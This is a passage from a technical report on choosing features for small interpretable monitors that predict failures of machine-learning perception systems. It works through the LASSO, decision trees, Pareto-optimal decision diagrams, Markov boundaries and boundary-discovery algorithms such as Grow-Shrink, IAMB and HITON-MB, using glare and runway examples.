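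In the glare example with rescaled features, D gets a nonzero weight once λ drops below 0.20, G below 0.12 and S below 0.06. B's weight stays at zero throughout. S enters last because it is uncorrelated with failure on its own. It becomes useful only after D has a substantial weight and the model starts to predict too many failures in frames with a sensor fault. The LASSO then gives S a negative weight to correct this.

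The LASSO chooses the right features when it can keep three. When it can keep only two, it chooses D and G, although D and S would be better even by the LASSO's own measure of error. A linear model explains 51% of the variation in Y using D and S, but 46% using D and G. The LASSO misses the better pair because it replaces a hard search over sets of features with a problem that a computer can solve quickly.

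When several features are nearly identical, the LASSO may keep one almost arbitrarily and switch to another on a new sample. This hardly affects accuracy, but it can mislead an inspector who assumes the selected feature is special. Because the model is linear, the effect of a sensor fault also can't depend on disagreement unless someone adds a feature that combines the two.

A decision tree can do this automatically. The usual learner picks the test that best separates failures from normal cases, splits the data and repeats within each branch. In the glare example, it starts with D if it measures separation by mutual information. Among the frames with disagreement, S provides 0.37 bits and G only 0.22, so the tree tests for a fault next. These two tests reproduce the short tree at the start of this report. The learner finds S easily because it rescores features after each split, using only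 the cases in that branch.

The learner never revisits a split, so a poor first test can force many later ones. Each split also leaves less data for the next. In 1,000 frames, only about 175 have a disagreement, and 73 of those have a fault. A short list of features doesn't guarantee a short tree either, as Cluitmans's five-signal monitors showed.

### Trading accuracy against size

One remedy is to limit the size of the classifier directly and search over its features and structure together. In the glare example, a tree with no tests is right on 88% of frames, the best tree with one test on 90%, and the best with two on 95%. A third test doesn't improve accuracy. These three trees are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other tree improves on any of them in accuracy or size without being worse in the other. The engineer can then decide whether five more percentage points of accuracy justify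 reading a second test.

Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, compute such a list for any system they can query. Their interpretations are small classifiers that imitate a larger one. They use decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge. The user supplies the possible tests and a limit on the number of nodes.

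The correctness measure is the share of sampled inputs on which the diagram and the larger system give the same answer. Users can give some samples more weight, for example those on which the larger system raises an alarm. The explainability measure rewards small diagrams and tests that the user prefers. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, write it out for a tree with m tests as

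$$(n_{\max}-m)(w_{\max}+1)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i,$$

where $n_{\max}$ is the largest number of tests allowed, $w_i$ is the user's weight for test i and $w_{\max}$ is the highest such weight. For their version of the runway example, the weights are 4 for time of day, 3 for starting position and 1 for clouds. Every extra test therefore lowers the score, by one point if it concerns the time, two for the position and four for clouds. The measure reflects size and stated preference. Neither paper tests whether people understand the higher-scoring classifiers better.

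The search turns the problem into a logical formula over yes/no variables and gives it to a weighted MaxSAT solver. The formula has hard conditions, which any solution must satisfy, and soft conditions, which are optional and carry weights. The hard conditions ensure that each node has exactly one test, every branch leads somewhere and the diagram has no loops. The soft conditions include one for each sample the diagram should match, one for each node it could leave unused and one for each preferred test. The solver looks for the assignment that satisfies all the hard conditions and the greatest total weight of soft ones. That assignment describes a Pareto-optimal diagram.

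To find the rest, the algorithm searches separately among diagrams with lower and with higher explainability. Each new result splits the remaining range again, until the solver proves that there are no more to find. The final list has one diagram for every Pareto-optimal pair of scores on the sample.

### Three monitors for a runway

The larger system in the runway example is itself a monitor, a decision tree with more than 800 nodes trained on 200 simulations. It uses the time of day, the clouds and the aircraft's starting position to predict whether the camera-based perception system can be trusted. In the training data, a run is a failure if the aircraft was more than 2.5 metres from the centreline for more than ten steps. The small diagrams can use three time periods, six types of cloud and four ranges of starting position, so they distinguish at most 72 situations.

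Torfah and colleagues show three of the resulting diagrams. For a tool that adds the two scores with fixed weights, the last column of the table gives the weight on correctness, out of 1, at which the tool would select each diagram from these three.

| Diagram | Correctness | Explainability | Weight on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most explainable | 0.61 | 0.95 | below 0.17 |
| Compromise | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.17 to 0.82 |
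| Most accurate | 0.94 | 0.71 | above 0.82 |

Under the compromise rule, the perception system counts as trustworthy in the morning if the aircraft starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline, and at any time if it starts within 0.5 metres. Its agreement is four percentage points lower, but it needs no information about clouds. In the earlier TaxiNet experiments, afternoon alarms were much rarer under heavy cloud, so this rule probably raises some needless alarms on overcast afternoons. Because the rule is short enough to state in one sentence, an engineer can see this weakness and decide whether to accept it.

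A correctness of 0.90 means 90% agreement with the 800-node tree, and nobody compared the small diagrams with actual failures. If the tree misses a type of failure, a diagram that matches it perfectly will miss it too. Agreement also counts missed and unnecessary alerts together, so recall is unknown. An engineer with labelled runs can avoid copying the tree's mistakes by matching the diagrams to the labels instead.

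The statistical guarantee concerns how many samples the search needs. Let $|\mathcal{E}|$ be the number of possible diagrams, ε the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance that the guarantee fails. If some diagram in the class reproduces the larger system exactly, then

$$\frac{\ln(|\mathcal{E}|/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

samples are enough. Without that assumption the requirement is

$$\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{E}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

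Torfah and colleagues make the assumption and set both ε and δ to 0.05, which gives 333 samples for the runway example. The assumption is hard to defend here, because a diagram with seven nodes is unlikely to reproduce a tree with more than 800. Even the most accurate of the three diagrams disagrees with the tree on 6% of the samples. The second formula would require about 14,000 samples for the same tolerance. With 333 samples, it guarantees only that the selected diagram is within about 32 percentage points of the best one in the class, rather than 5. These are worst-case bounds, and the real gap is probably much smaller.

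More samples also make the problem harder to solve, because the formula grows in proportion to the number of samples. With 333 samples, the search found seven Pareto-optimal diagrams on an ordinary computer. A typical step took about six seconds, and the slowest took over six minutes. With 555 samples, it found five diagrams, and the slowest step took more than ten minutes. The list of diagrams is exact only for the sample used to find it, so it can change when the sample does, as it did here.

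### A local guarantee for larger problems

The runway example has three features. To handle more, Joshi and colleagues settle for local optimality. A tree is locally Pareto-optimal if no other tree improves on it while staying within a small window of its scores. If c and e are the tree's correctness and explainability, and $\delta_c$ and $\delta_e$ the widths of the window, then no other tree may have scores (c′, e′) with

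$$c\le c'\le c+\delta_c,\qquad e\le e'\le e+\delta_e,$$

and at least one of the two scores strictly higher than the original.

This means the user can't be sure that there isn't a much better tree. For example, if the window is 0.023 wide, a tree with a correctness of 0.80 can pass even if another tree with the same explainability has a correctness of 0.90, because the better tree lies outside the window. In return, the user can stop the program at any time and keep what it has found so far.

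The program spends half its time on Monte Carlo tree search. This method starts from an empty tree, fills in one node at a time with a test or a final answer, completes the rest at random and uses the scores to decide where to look next. It keeps a list of the best trees so far. The program spends the other half using a SAT solver, which determines whether a logical formula has a solution, to search the window around each tree on the list for a better one. If the solver finds one, the program replaces the tree and checks again. If the solver proves there is none, the program certifies the tree. Trees the solver has not finished checking when time runs out stay on the list without a certificate.

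Joshi and colleagues compared this program with the 2021 tool on 18 problems and discuss four in detail, with trees of at most five tests and a limit of 20 minutes. One of the four is the runway monitor. In the other three, the larger system is a small neural network trained on a public data set.

| Problem | Features | 2021 tool | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway monitor | 3 | complete list | all but one tree from the first phase already globally optimal |
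| Balance Scale | 4 | complete list | close to the complete list |
| Car Evaluation | 6 | no trees | at least four trees, two certified |
| Yeast | 8 | no trees | at least four trees, two certified |

On the two problems that the older tool could finish, the first phase alone found eight of the twelve globally optimal trees. In the runway example, the one first-phase tree that wasn't optimal had a correctness of 0.916, and the solver replaced it with an equally explainable tree whose correctness was 0.918. Car Evaluation and Yeast have no complete list of optimal trees for comparison, so nobody knows how far the certified trees are from the best possible ones.

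The certificates are also much more precise than the data behind them. The correctness window is ten samples wide, which for the runway monitor is 0.023 of roughly 435 samples. The improvement from 0.916 to 0.918 amounts to about one sample. This time the sample size does not depend on assuming an exact match, but the statistical tolerance is 0.25, more than ten times the width of the window. An engineer choosing between two trees that close together would learn more by testing both on fresh data.

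Even the larger problems here have only a handful of candidate features, each divided into a few ranges. A monitor that could read thousands of activations would first need a quick method, such as a filter or the LASSO, to shorten the list. If that method ranks features one at a time, it will discard a signal like the sensor fault before the joint search begins.

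## Know what a Markov boundary guarantees

None of the methods so far starts from a definition of the right answer. The Markov boundary is such a definition. Let X be the set of all candidate features and M a subset of it. M is a Markov blanket of the target Y if the features outside M add nothing to the prediction of Y:

$$P(Y\mid X)=P(Y\mid M).$$

A Markov blanket M is a Markov boundary if no proper subset of M is also a blanket. The full set of candidate features is always a blanket because it leaves nothing outside. Repeatedly dropping a feature that the remaining ones make useless reduces this set to a boundary, so at least one boundary always exists.

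Judea Pearl introduced the terms "Markov blanket" and "Markov boundary" in a 1988 book on reasoning under uncertainty. Usage varies, and Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues (2010), in *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection*, reserve "Markov blanket" for the minimal set. Koller and Sahami applied the idea to feature selection in 1996. *Using Markov Boundary Approach for Interpretable and Generalizable Feature Selection* (Bhattacharyya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) credits them with establishing that a Markov blanket is the optimal choice of features for accurate prediction.

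In 2003 Tsamardinos and Aliferis connected the Markov boundary to causal graphs and to the older notion of strong relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if it still changes the probability of the target even when the monitor already reads every other candidate. They proved that, under faithfulness, the strongly relevant features are exactly the boundary. In *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (2007), Nilsson, Peña and colleagues proved the same for any strictly positive distribution, a condition that real data are more likely to meet than faithfulness.

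### The boundary in the glare example

The causal graph of the glare example gives the probability of any combination of its five variables as a product:

$$P(G)\,P(Y\mid G)\,P(B\mid G)\,P(S)\,P(D\mid Y,S).$$

To find the probability of failure for a particular frame, we keep the factors that contain Y and rescale them so that failure and no failure add up to 1:

$$P(Y\mid G,B,S,D)=\frac{P(Y\mid G)\,P(D\mid Y,S)}{\sum_{y}P(y\mid G)\,P(D\mid y,S)}.$$

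Brightness B has disappeared, so glare, disagreement and sensor fault together form a blanket. They leave eight possible failure probabilities.

| Estimators disagree | Sensor fault | Failure probability with glare | Failure probability without glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.964 | 0.678 |
| yes | yes | 0.475 | 0.067 |
| no | no | 0.120 | 0.011 |
| no | yes | 0.100 | 0.009 |

{G, D, S} is a boundary because dropping any of the three features would merge entries that differ. If it dropped the sensor fault, for example, a monitor would have to use 0.33 for both the 0.678 and 0.067 entries.

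The sensor fault belongs to the Markov boundary even though it doesn't help predict failure on its own. When the estimators disagree, the probability of failure is 56%, but it rises to 85% if there is no sensor fault and falls to 16% if there is one. This effect is called explaining away, because a fault can account for the disagreement. When the estimators agree, there is little to explain, and a fault only lowers the probability from 2.7% to 2.2%.

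A boundary depends on the list of candidates. If the monitor can't read glare, the boundary becomes {B, D, S}, because brightness is the best remaining evidence of glare. If the alarm has to come before the failure, only glare is still useful, so the boundary shrinks to {G}.

### Spare features do no harm in theory

Any set that contains a blanket is also a blanket. Suppose M is a blanket and M′ is a larger set that includes it. The probability of Y given M′ is the average of P(Y | X) over whatever values the features outside M′ might take. But P(Y | X) equals P(Y | M) for all of those values, and M′ already fixes M, so there is nothing to average over:

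$$P(Y\mid M')=\mathbb{E}\big[P(Y\mid X)\mid M'\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[P(Y\mid M)\mid M'\big]=P(Y\mid M)=P(Y\mid X).$$

*Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables* (Liu and Liu, 2018) lists weak union, the rule behind this result, among those that hold for every probability distribution. The proof needs neither a causal graph nor faithfulness.

It also means that, with unlimited data, the boundary predicts no better than the full list of candidates. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary for Tabular Prediction*, locate the advantage in finite samples. For ordinary linear regression with Gaussian features and noise, n examples and p features that include the boundary, their formula gives an expected squared error of

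$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right),$$

where σ² is the noise that no model can remove. With 1,000 examples, a boundary of 40 features adds 4% to that minimum, while a full list of 400 adds 67%.

Wan and colleagues tested six kinds of model on 3,450 synthetic problems with 40 to 1,000 features, training each model once on all the features and once on the true boundary. Using the boundary reduced error by a median of 35% across the problems for ridge regression, a linear model that shrinks its weights but keeps every feature, but by only 2% for the LASSO, which already discards features. These gains depend on knowing the true boundary, which nobody does on a real project.

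Leaving out a boundary feature is usually a worse mistake than including a redundant one. A redundant feature does less harm as the data grow, but more data can't replace the information lost with a missing boundary feature. In every comparison that Wan and colleagues report, removing a true boundary feature raised the error more than adding a redundant one. This is a reason to keep a doubtful feature in a monitor, as long as a person can still read the classifier.

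### One boundary or several

Write Y ⊥ A | C for "Y is conditionally independent of A given C". The boundary is unique if the distribution has the intersection property:

$$Y\perp A_1\mid C\cup A_2\ \text{ and }\ Y\perp A_2\mid C\cup A_1\ \Rightarrow\ Y\perp A_1\cup A_2\mid C.$$

In words, if each of two groups of features adds nothing once the monitor reads the other, the monitor can do without both. This fails for exact copies. If the system logs glare twice, each copy makes the other redundant, but dropping both loses information. There are then two Markov boundaries, each containing one copy. Neither copy is strongly relevant, so an engineer who kept only the strongly relevant features would lose glare.

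To see why intersection rules this out, suppose that $M_1$ and $M_2$ are both boundaries. Let C be the features they share, $A_1$ the rest of $M_1$, and $A_2$ the rest of $M_2$. Since $M_1$ is a blanket, $A_2$ adds nothing given C and $A_1$. Likewise, $A_1$ adds nothing given C and $A_2$, since $M_2$ is a blanket. By intersection, $A_1$ and $A_2$ together add nothing given C. The features outside both boundaries add nothing either, so C is a blanket. A boundary contains no smaller blanket, so $M_1$, $M_2$ and C are the same set.

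Strictly positive distributions have the intersection property. For yes/no features, a distribution is strictly positive if every combination of values has a nonzero probability. This is true in the glare example, so {G, D, S} is its only boundary. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (Strobl and Visweswaran, 2015) gives another sufficient condition for continuous data, which allows some impossible combinations as long as the possible ones form a suitably connected region.

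Researchers disagree about how often real data meet these conditions. Nilsson and colleagues argue that measurement noise makes most practical distributions strictly positive. Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013), in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, hold that data with several boundaries are common in practice. Strobl and Visweswaran consider the evidence from molecular data inconclusive, because a small sample can make one boundary look like several.

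The noise argument is weaker for monitors because engineers often add signals that they compute from other signals. In Cluitmans's driving monitor, for example, each speed is the difference between two successive distances. Even when the distances are noisy, the speed matches them exactly, so most combinations of the three numbers remain impossible. Such a data set may still have a single boundary, but strict positivity no longer guarantees it. Liu and Liu prove that the intersection property fails exactly when there is information equivalence, meaning that two sets of features carry the same information about the target and either can replace the other.

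### Reading the boundary off a causal graph

The target's parents, children and spouses form a blanket if the causal Markov condition holds and the monitor can read them all. If faithfulness also holds, none of them is unnecessary. In the glare example, the parent G, the child D and the spouse S make up the boundary calculated above.

Without faithfulness, the boundary can be smaller than the graph suggests. Suppose glare also disturbed the estimators directly, and the probabilities happened to balance so that glare gave no further information about failure once D and S were known. Glare would still be a direct cause of failure, but it would lie outside the boundary, so a list of boundary features would not show that a hood over the lens would prevent failures.

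Missing variables cause a different problem. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' conditions for reading the boundary off the graph include causal sufficiency, which means that every common cause of the measured variables is also measured. If nobody logs glare, brightness enters the boundary even though it is not a parent, child or spouse of failure. An engineer who kept only the measured members of the original graph's boundary would choose D and S and lose some information about failure.

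### What a greedy search needs

A greedy search, which adds one feature at a time, can miss features that help only together. For example, a system might fail exactly when two independent switches, each on half the time, have different settings. Knowing one switch's setting still leaves a 50% chance of failure, so a greedy search stops without adding either, although the two together predict every failure.

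The composition property excludes such cases:

$$Y\perp A_1\mid C\ \text{ and }\ Y\perp A_2\mid C\ \Rightarrow\ Y\perp A_1\cup A_2\mid C.$$

If no remaining feature is informative on its own given the current set, composition implies that the remaining features are also uninformative together, so the current set is a Markov blanket. A backward pass can then remove any unnecessary features. Under composition, a useful feature can still be uninformative on its own, as the sensor fault is until the search adds disagreement.

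In *Towards Scalable and Data Efficient Learning of Markov Boundaries*, Peña, Nilsson and colleagues (2006) prove that a simple forward-backward search finds a Markov boundary if the distribution has the composition property and the independence tests give correct answers. Every faithful distribution has this property, and so do many others, including some with several boundaries. Composition also still holds when some variables are unmeasured, whereas faithfulness may fail. Nilsson and colleagues therefore consider composition the more realistic assumption.

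| Guarantee | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The features outside the boundary add nothing | the definition alone |
| Any set that contains the boundary is also sufficient | the definition alone |
| There is only one boundary | intersection, which strict positivity ensures |
| Parents, children and spouses form a blanket | the causal Markov condition, with all of these variables available |
| Parents, children and spouses form the boundary | faithfulness and causal sufficiency as well |
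| A greedy forward-backward search finds a boundary | composition and correct independence tests |

### When the boundary gives the best predictions

None of these guarantees mentions a classifier. Statnikov and colleagues supply the link in a theorem that Strobl and Visweswaran restate and extend to minimal sets. It has two conditions:

1. The performance metric reaches its maximum only when the model's probabilities match the true P(Y | X).
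2. The learner can approximate any conditional distribution.

Under these conditions, a set of features gives the best possible performance if and only if it is a Markov blanket. It does so with no superfluous features if and only if it is a Markov boundary. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* reports an equivalent result for gene signatures, which are small sets of genes that predict a disease or another trait.

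The argument is easy to follow if the metric is the average log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives high probability to what happened. A model that reads only the features V can at best learn P(Y | V). Compared with a model that reads everything, it loses exactly the information about Y that the omitted features would add, which is zero only if V is a blanket. The glare example shows how much information each choice of features retains.

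| Features the monitor reads | Information about failure (bits) |
|---|---|
| G, S | 0.106 |
| G, D | 0.270 |
| D, S | 0.273 |
| B, D, S | 0.299 |
| G, D, S | 0.317 |
| all four | 0.317 |

Squared error also meets the metric condition when the target is yes or no, because the average of a 0/1 variable is the probability that it equals 1. It doesn't meet the condition for a numerical target because, as Wan and colleagues point out, a feature may change the target's spread without changing its average. For example, haze might make an aircraft's deviations from the centreline larger in both directions. Haze would then belong to the Markov boundary of the deviation but wouldn't improve a squared-error prediction of it. Haze would improve the prediction if the target were whether the aircraft is more than 2.5 metres off the centreline, because it changes the probability of that. AUC fails the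 condition even for yes/no targets, since it depends only on the order of the scores and stays the same if they are all doubled.

Interpretable monitors usually violate the learner condition. The eight failure probabilities in the glare example are all different, so a decision tree needs seven tests to reproduce them, but the short tree has only two. A linear score for the log-odds of failure comes much closer. It can match all eight if it has weights for G, D and S, plus one for the combination of disagreement and fault. Without that extra weight, it can't represent that a fault matters far more when the estimators disagree.

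A feature outside the boundary can be worth adding for a restricted classifier if it makes a condition easier to express, as Cluitmans's speed signals did for decision trees. Aliferis and colleagues credit Tsamardinos and Aliferis with the general point that no definition of relevance identifies the right features independently of the learner and the metric, and that no filter is therefore optimal for every purpose.

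### An alarm rule may need fewer features

A monitor usually has to output an alarm or no alarm, and many different probabilities lead to the same decision. If a false alarm costs $c_F$ and a missed failure costs $c_M$, the cheapest rule is to raise an alarm when

$$P(Y=1\mid X)>\frac{c_F}{c_F+c_M}.$$

When both kinds of error count equally, the threshold is 0.5. In the table of eight probabilities, only frames with a disagreement and no fault exceed it, with or without glare. The best rule therefore needs D and S but not G, although G is in the boundary. The forward wrapper in the previous section stopped at the same two features because it also counted the errors equally.

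If a missed failure is one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.4. Frames with glare, a disagreement and a fault have a failure probability of 0.475, so they now justify an alarm, and the monitor has to read glare to identify them. Glare also matters at a high threshold such as 0.7, where a disagreement without a fault justifies an alarm only if there is glare. At thresholds between 0.475 and 0.678, glare doesn't affect the decision to raise an alarm.

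Nilsson and colleagues prove that if the distribution is strictly positive and no appreciable share of cases falls exactly on the threshold, the classifier with the fewest errors depends only on boundary features. It may not use all of them. In their counterexample, a single feature x lies between 0 and 1, and the probability of a "yes" is x/2. The boundary consists of x alone, but the probability never exceeds one half, so the best classifier predicts "no" for every value of x.

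Rare failures produce the same result in practice. A disagreement without a fault multiplies the odds of failure by 40. If only one frame in 1,000 were a failure, that would raise the probability of failure to about 4%, and at a threshold of 0.5 the best monitor would never raise an alarm and would need no features. It is therefore safer to decide how to weigh missed failures against false alarms before dropping boundary features. The full boundary supports the best decision at every threshold, while a smaller set may be adequate only for the threshold used to choose it.

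A computed signal can shorten the list further. Suppose the engineers log a new signal that is on when the estimators disagree and there is no fault. The boundary remains {G, D, S}, because D and S determine the new signal. Yet a monitor that reads only the new signal makes the best possible decision on every frame at a threshold of 0.5. Nilsson and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes strict positivity, which fails when one feature is an exact function of others.

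### Properties that the definition leaves out

A Markov boundary can be large. In Wan and colleagues' synthetic problems, it can contain from 5% to 95% of the features. If each of 3,000 activations carried a little information about a failure that the others did not, all 3,000 would be in the boundary. An engineer who wants five features then has to decide what information to give up, and the definition doesn't rank the features.

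A boundary feature also doesn't have to mean anything to a person. An opaque feature such as "neuron 2,113 is high" can satisfy every condition above.

The definition also doesn't account for cost. Measuring glare might require a separate light sensor, whereas brightness can be computed from the image. With brightness in place of glare, the monitor keeps 0.299 of the 0.317 bits, and its best decisions at a threshold of 0.5 are the same. At a threshold of 0.4 they differ, because a bright reading raises the failure probability for a disagreement with a fault only to 0.36, which is below the threshold. Whether the light sensor is worth buying depends on the value of catching roughly eight more failures per 1,000 frames and the harm from about as many extra false alarms.

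Finally, a boundary describes the conditions under which the data was collected. Wan and colleagues' theorem assumes the same causal graph in training and in use, and *Causal Markov Boundaries* (2021) extends the definition to predictions about what happens after an intervention. If technicians modified the estimators so that a sensor fault no longer disturbed them, the fault would no longer be in the boundary. A monitor that still treated the fault as a harmless explanation for disagreement would then ignore real failures.

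## Estimate the boundary from data

In the glare example, the Markov boundary followed from known probabilities. A real project has only recorded cases, so an algorithm has to find the boundary by repeatedly testing whether a feature still carries information about the failure once certain other features are known. Real tests are sometimes wrong, but we first assume they are always right so that we can explain the search itself.

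### Grow-Shrink

Dimitris Margaritis and Sebastian Thrun published Grow-Shrink in 1999. Aliferis and colleagues describe it as the first published algorithm that provably finds the boundary under stated assumptions. It has four steps:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Go through the features outside the set in a fixed order. Add a feature if it depends on the target given the features already in the set.
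3. Repeat step 2 until a complete pass adds nothing.
4. Go through the features in the set. Remove a feature if it is independent of the target given the others.

The run below takes the features in the order brightness (B), disagreement (D), glare (G), sensor fault (S). With perfect tests, a feature counts as independent only if it adds exactly zero information.

| Phase | Feature tested | Features known | Extra information about Y (bits) | Result |
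|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | B | none | 0.062 | add |
| Grow | D | B | 0.183 | add |
| Grow | G | B, D | 0.025 | add |
| Grow | S | B, D, G | 0.047 | add |
| Shrink | B | D, G, S | 0 | remove |
| Shrink | D | G, S | 0.211 | keep |
| Shrink | G | D, S | 0.044 | keep |
| Shrink | S | D, G | 0.047 | keep |

Brightness enters the set because glare is not yet in it, and is removed once glare has been added. This leaves {D, G, S}, the correct boundary.

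Now suppose the order starts with S. A sensor fault alone does not help predict failure, so the first pass skips S and adds B, D and G. The second pass tests S again with D in the set and adds it. An implementation that stopped after one pass would return only {D, G}, which is a worse pair for an alarm rule than D and S.

Repeated passes do not help with the two switches described earlier, because neither ever enters the set. Tsamardinos and Aliferis (2003) use this case in *Algorithms for Large Scale Markov Blanket Discovery* to show that Grow-Shrink can fail even when the boundary is unique.

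### IAMB ranks the features again after each addition

Grow-Shrink normally sorts the features once, by how strongly each is associated with the target on its own. In the glare example this gives the order D, G, B, S, which works well because brightness never enters. Sorting this way works less well with hundreds of features. Spouses such as the sensor fault have little or no association with the target on their own, so they come near the end of the order. By the time the algorithm reaches them, many useless features may have entered, and every later test has to condition on all of those.

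IAMB (incremental association Markov blanket) keeps the two phases but re-ranks the features after each addition, always adding the one with the most information about the target given the current set. In the glare example, D enters first. Given D, the sensor fault has 0.064 bits and glare has 0.061, so the fault moves from last place to second. Glare enters next with 0.044 bits, and brightness then adds no further information. The interIAMB variant runs the shrinking phase after every addition, which keeps the set small throughout.

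Tsamardinos and Aliferis compared these methods on random causal graphs with 50, 200 and 1,000 variables and samples of 1,000 to 20,000 cases. The table gives each method's AUC, averaged over the three graph sizes. AUC measures how well a method separated the true boundary from the other variables as its threshold varied.

| The target's boundary | IAMB | Grow-Shrink | Ranking features one at a time |
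|---|---|---|---|
| three parents, two children, one spouse | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| one parent, two children, four spouses | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The crudest method performed best when the target had one spouse, but with four spouses, both it and Grow-Shrink fell well behind IAMB. Each row covers a single target whose neighbourhood stayed fixed while the graph around it grew, so the evidence for the exact numbers is thin, but the pattern matches what we would expect from the argument about spouses. The paper recommends one-at-a-time ranking or Grow-Shrink below about 300 cases, because IAMB's repeated ranking needs more data.

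### HITON-MB tests against small subsets

Both algorithms still condition on the whole current set. HITON-MB avoids this by looking for the target's parents and children first and its spouses afterwards. Aliferis and colleagues give several versions, and the one below is "semi-interleaved":

1. Rank the features by their association with the target and discard those with none.
2. Add them to a candidate list in that order. Drop a new candidate at once if some subset of the other candidates makes it independent of the target. After the last addition, check the whole list again in the same way.
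3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with each surviving candidate in the role of the target. This finds the candidate's own parents and children, which are possible spouses of the original target.
4. For each possible spouse, look up the subset that made it independent of the target, add the shared candidate to that subset and test again. If the two are now dependent, the feature is a spouse.

In the glare example, step 1 discards the sensor fault. Step 2 keeps D and G but drops B, because brightness is redundant given glare alone. Step 3 finds that D's neighbours are the failure and the sensor fault, and G's are the failure and brightness. Step 4 adds the fault back as a spouse, because it is independent of failure when nothing else is known but dependent once D is known. Step 4 leaves brightness out because it is still independent of failure given glare.

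HITON-MB needs about twenty tests here, compared with eight for Grow-Shrink, but none of its tests conditions on more than one variable, while Grow-Shrink had to condition on three. Engineers who want to compare the methods on their own data can start with *Causal Learner* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2021), which provides open MATLAB code for fifteen boundary algorithms, including these three.

### The cost in tests and in data

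For each feature it adds, IAMB calculates one association per remaining candidate. With 1,000 candidates and a boundary of ten features, that comes to roughly 11,000 calculations, plus ten tests for the shrinking phase. HITON-MB has to try subsets, and the number of subsets doubles with every parent or child. If every variable has m neighbours and there are N features, Aliferis and colleagues put the number of tests in the order of

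$$N\,m\,2^m$$

after some optimisation. For 1,000 features this is 160,000 tests with five neighbours and about ten million with ten.

The reason to accept that drawback is the amount of data each test needs. A table-based test on yes/no variables splits the cases into cells, one for every combination of values of the feature, the target and the conditioning features. Five conditioning features make 128 cells and six make 256. If engineers require at least five cases per cell, 1,000 cases are enough for five conditioning features but not for six. Grow-Shrink and IAMB have to condition on the rest of the boundary, so they couldn't confirm a boundary with more than six features, however good their search. HITON-MB might never need to condition on that many features at once. Tests for continuous features have different data requirements, but they also lose power as the conditioning set grows.

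If a feature is tested on its own with too few cases for a reliable result, HITON-MB's implementation assumes no association. It doesn't remove a feature on the basis of an unreliable conditional test. Users can also cap the size of the conditioning sets. A cap of three reduces the subsets of ten candidates from 1,024 to 176, but leaves some false members in the list. For example, suppose that heat fogs the lens and slows the processor, and that each of these causes failures. Temperature is redundant only given both the fogging and the slowdown, so a cap of one would leave it in the list.

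### Selectors trained by gradient descent

Two recent methods train a neural network instead of running the sequence of tests. *Gradient-based Causal Feature Selection* (Ling, Guo and colleagues, 2025) stores the strength of every possible arrow in a matrix and trains a network to reconstruct the variables near the target through that matrix. One penalty pushes weak arrows to zero and another rules out cycles, so ordinary gradient descent can do the search. On nonlinear synthetic data with 1,500 variables and 5,000 cases, the method reached an F1 score of 0.59, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of boundary features found and the share of selected features that belong in the boundary. The best rival in the main comparison reached 0.33, but it ran in a second and a half, while the new method took about ten minutes. The new method still missed about two in five boundary features.

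An amortised selector is trained once and can then return a boundary for many different targets. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network of gates, one per feature, together with a second network that learns to transform the target's distribution given all features into its distribution given the gated ones. Halfway through, this transformation has zero velocity everywhere if and only if the two distributions match, so training penalises both that velocity and open gates. On 64 variables and 2,048 cases, the basic version trained in 30 seconds and recovered the graph with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.97, depending on the type of data. Wang and colleagues estimated that a comparably flexible independence test would take 24 hours. Another version reached an even higher AUC, but its design favours neighbours in a sequence, which helped because the true graph was a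 chain. The method is harder to use for monitors because it does not apply directly to discrete variables, and a monitor's target is usually a yes/no failure.

### What the true boundary is worth

Wan and colleagues generated the 3,450 synthetic regression problems from random causal graphs, with 1,000 cases per problem. The relations between variables came from six families, some linear and some nonlinear. The table shows the median reduction in test root mean squared error for all six models when they used the true boundary instead of the full feature set.

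| Model | How it works | Reduction in error with the true boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | linear, shrinks all weights but keeps them | 35% |
| MLP | a standard neural network | 24% |
| TabICL | a transformer pre-trained on synthetic tables | 18% |
| TabPFN | a transformer pre-trained on synthetic tables | 12% |
| XGBoost | an ensemble of decision trees | 4% |
| LASSO | linear, sets many weights to zero | 2% |

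The models at the bottom already ignore most useless features, so they have little to gain. The size of the gains for TabPFN and TabICL is more surprising, because users normally give these models the entire table and rely on them to discount irrelevant features. The gains were small below 200 features and in dense graphs, and largest when there were many features and most were redundant. They differed little between linear and nonlinear relations.

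The formula given earlier for ordinary linear regression follows from the imprecision of the estimated weights. Let X be the table of n training cases with p features, boundary included, Σ the covariance of the features and σ² the variance of the noise. The weights have covariance $\sigma^2(X^\top X)^{-1}$, and for Gaussian features the average of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ is $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-p-1)$. The average extra squared error on a new case is therefore

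$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma\,(X^\top X)^{-1}\big)\big]=\frac{\sigma^2\,p}{n-p-1}.$$

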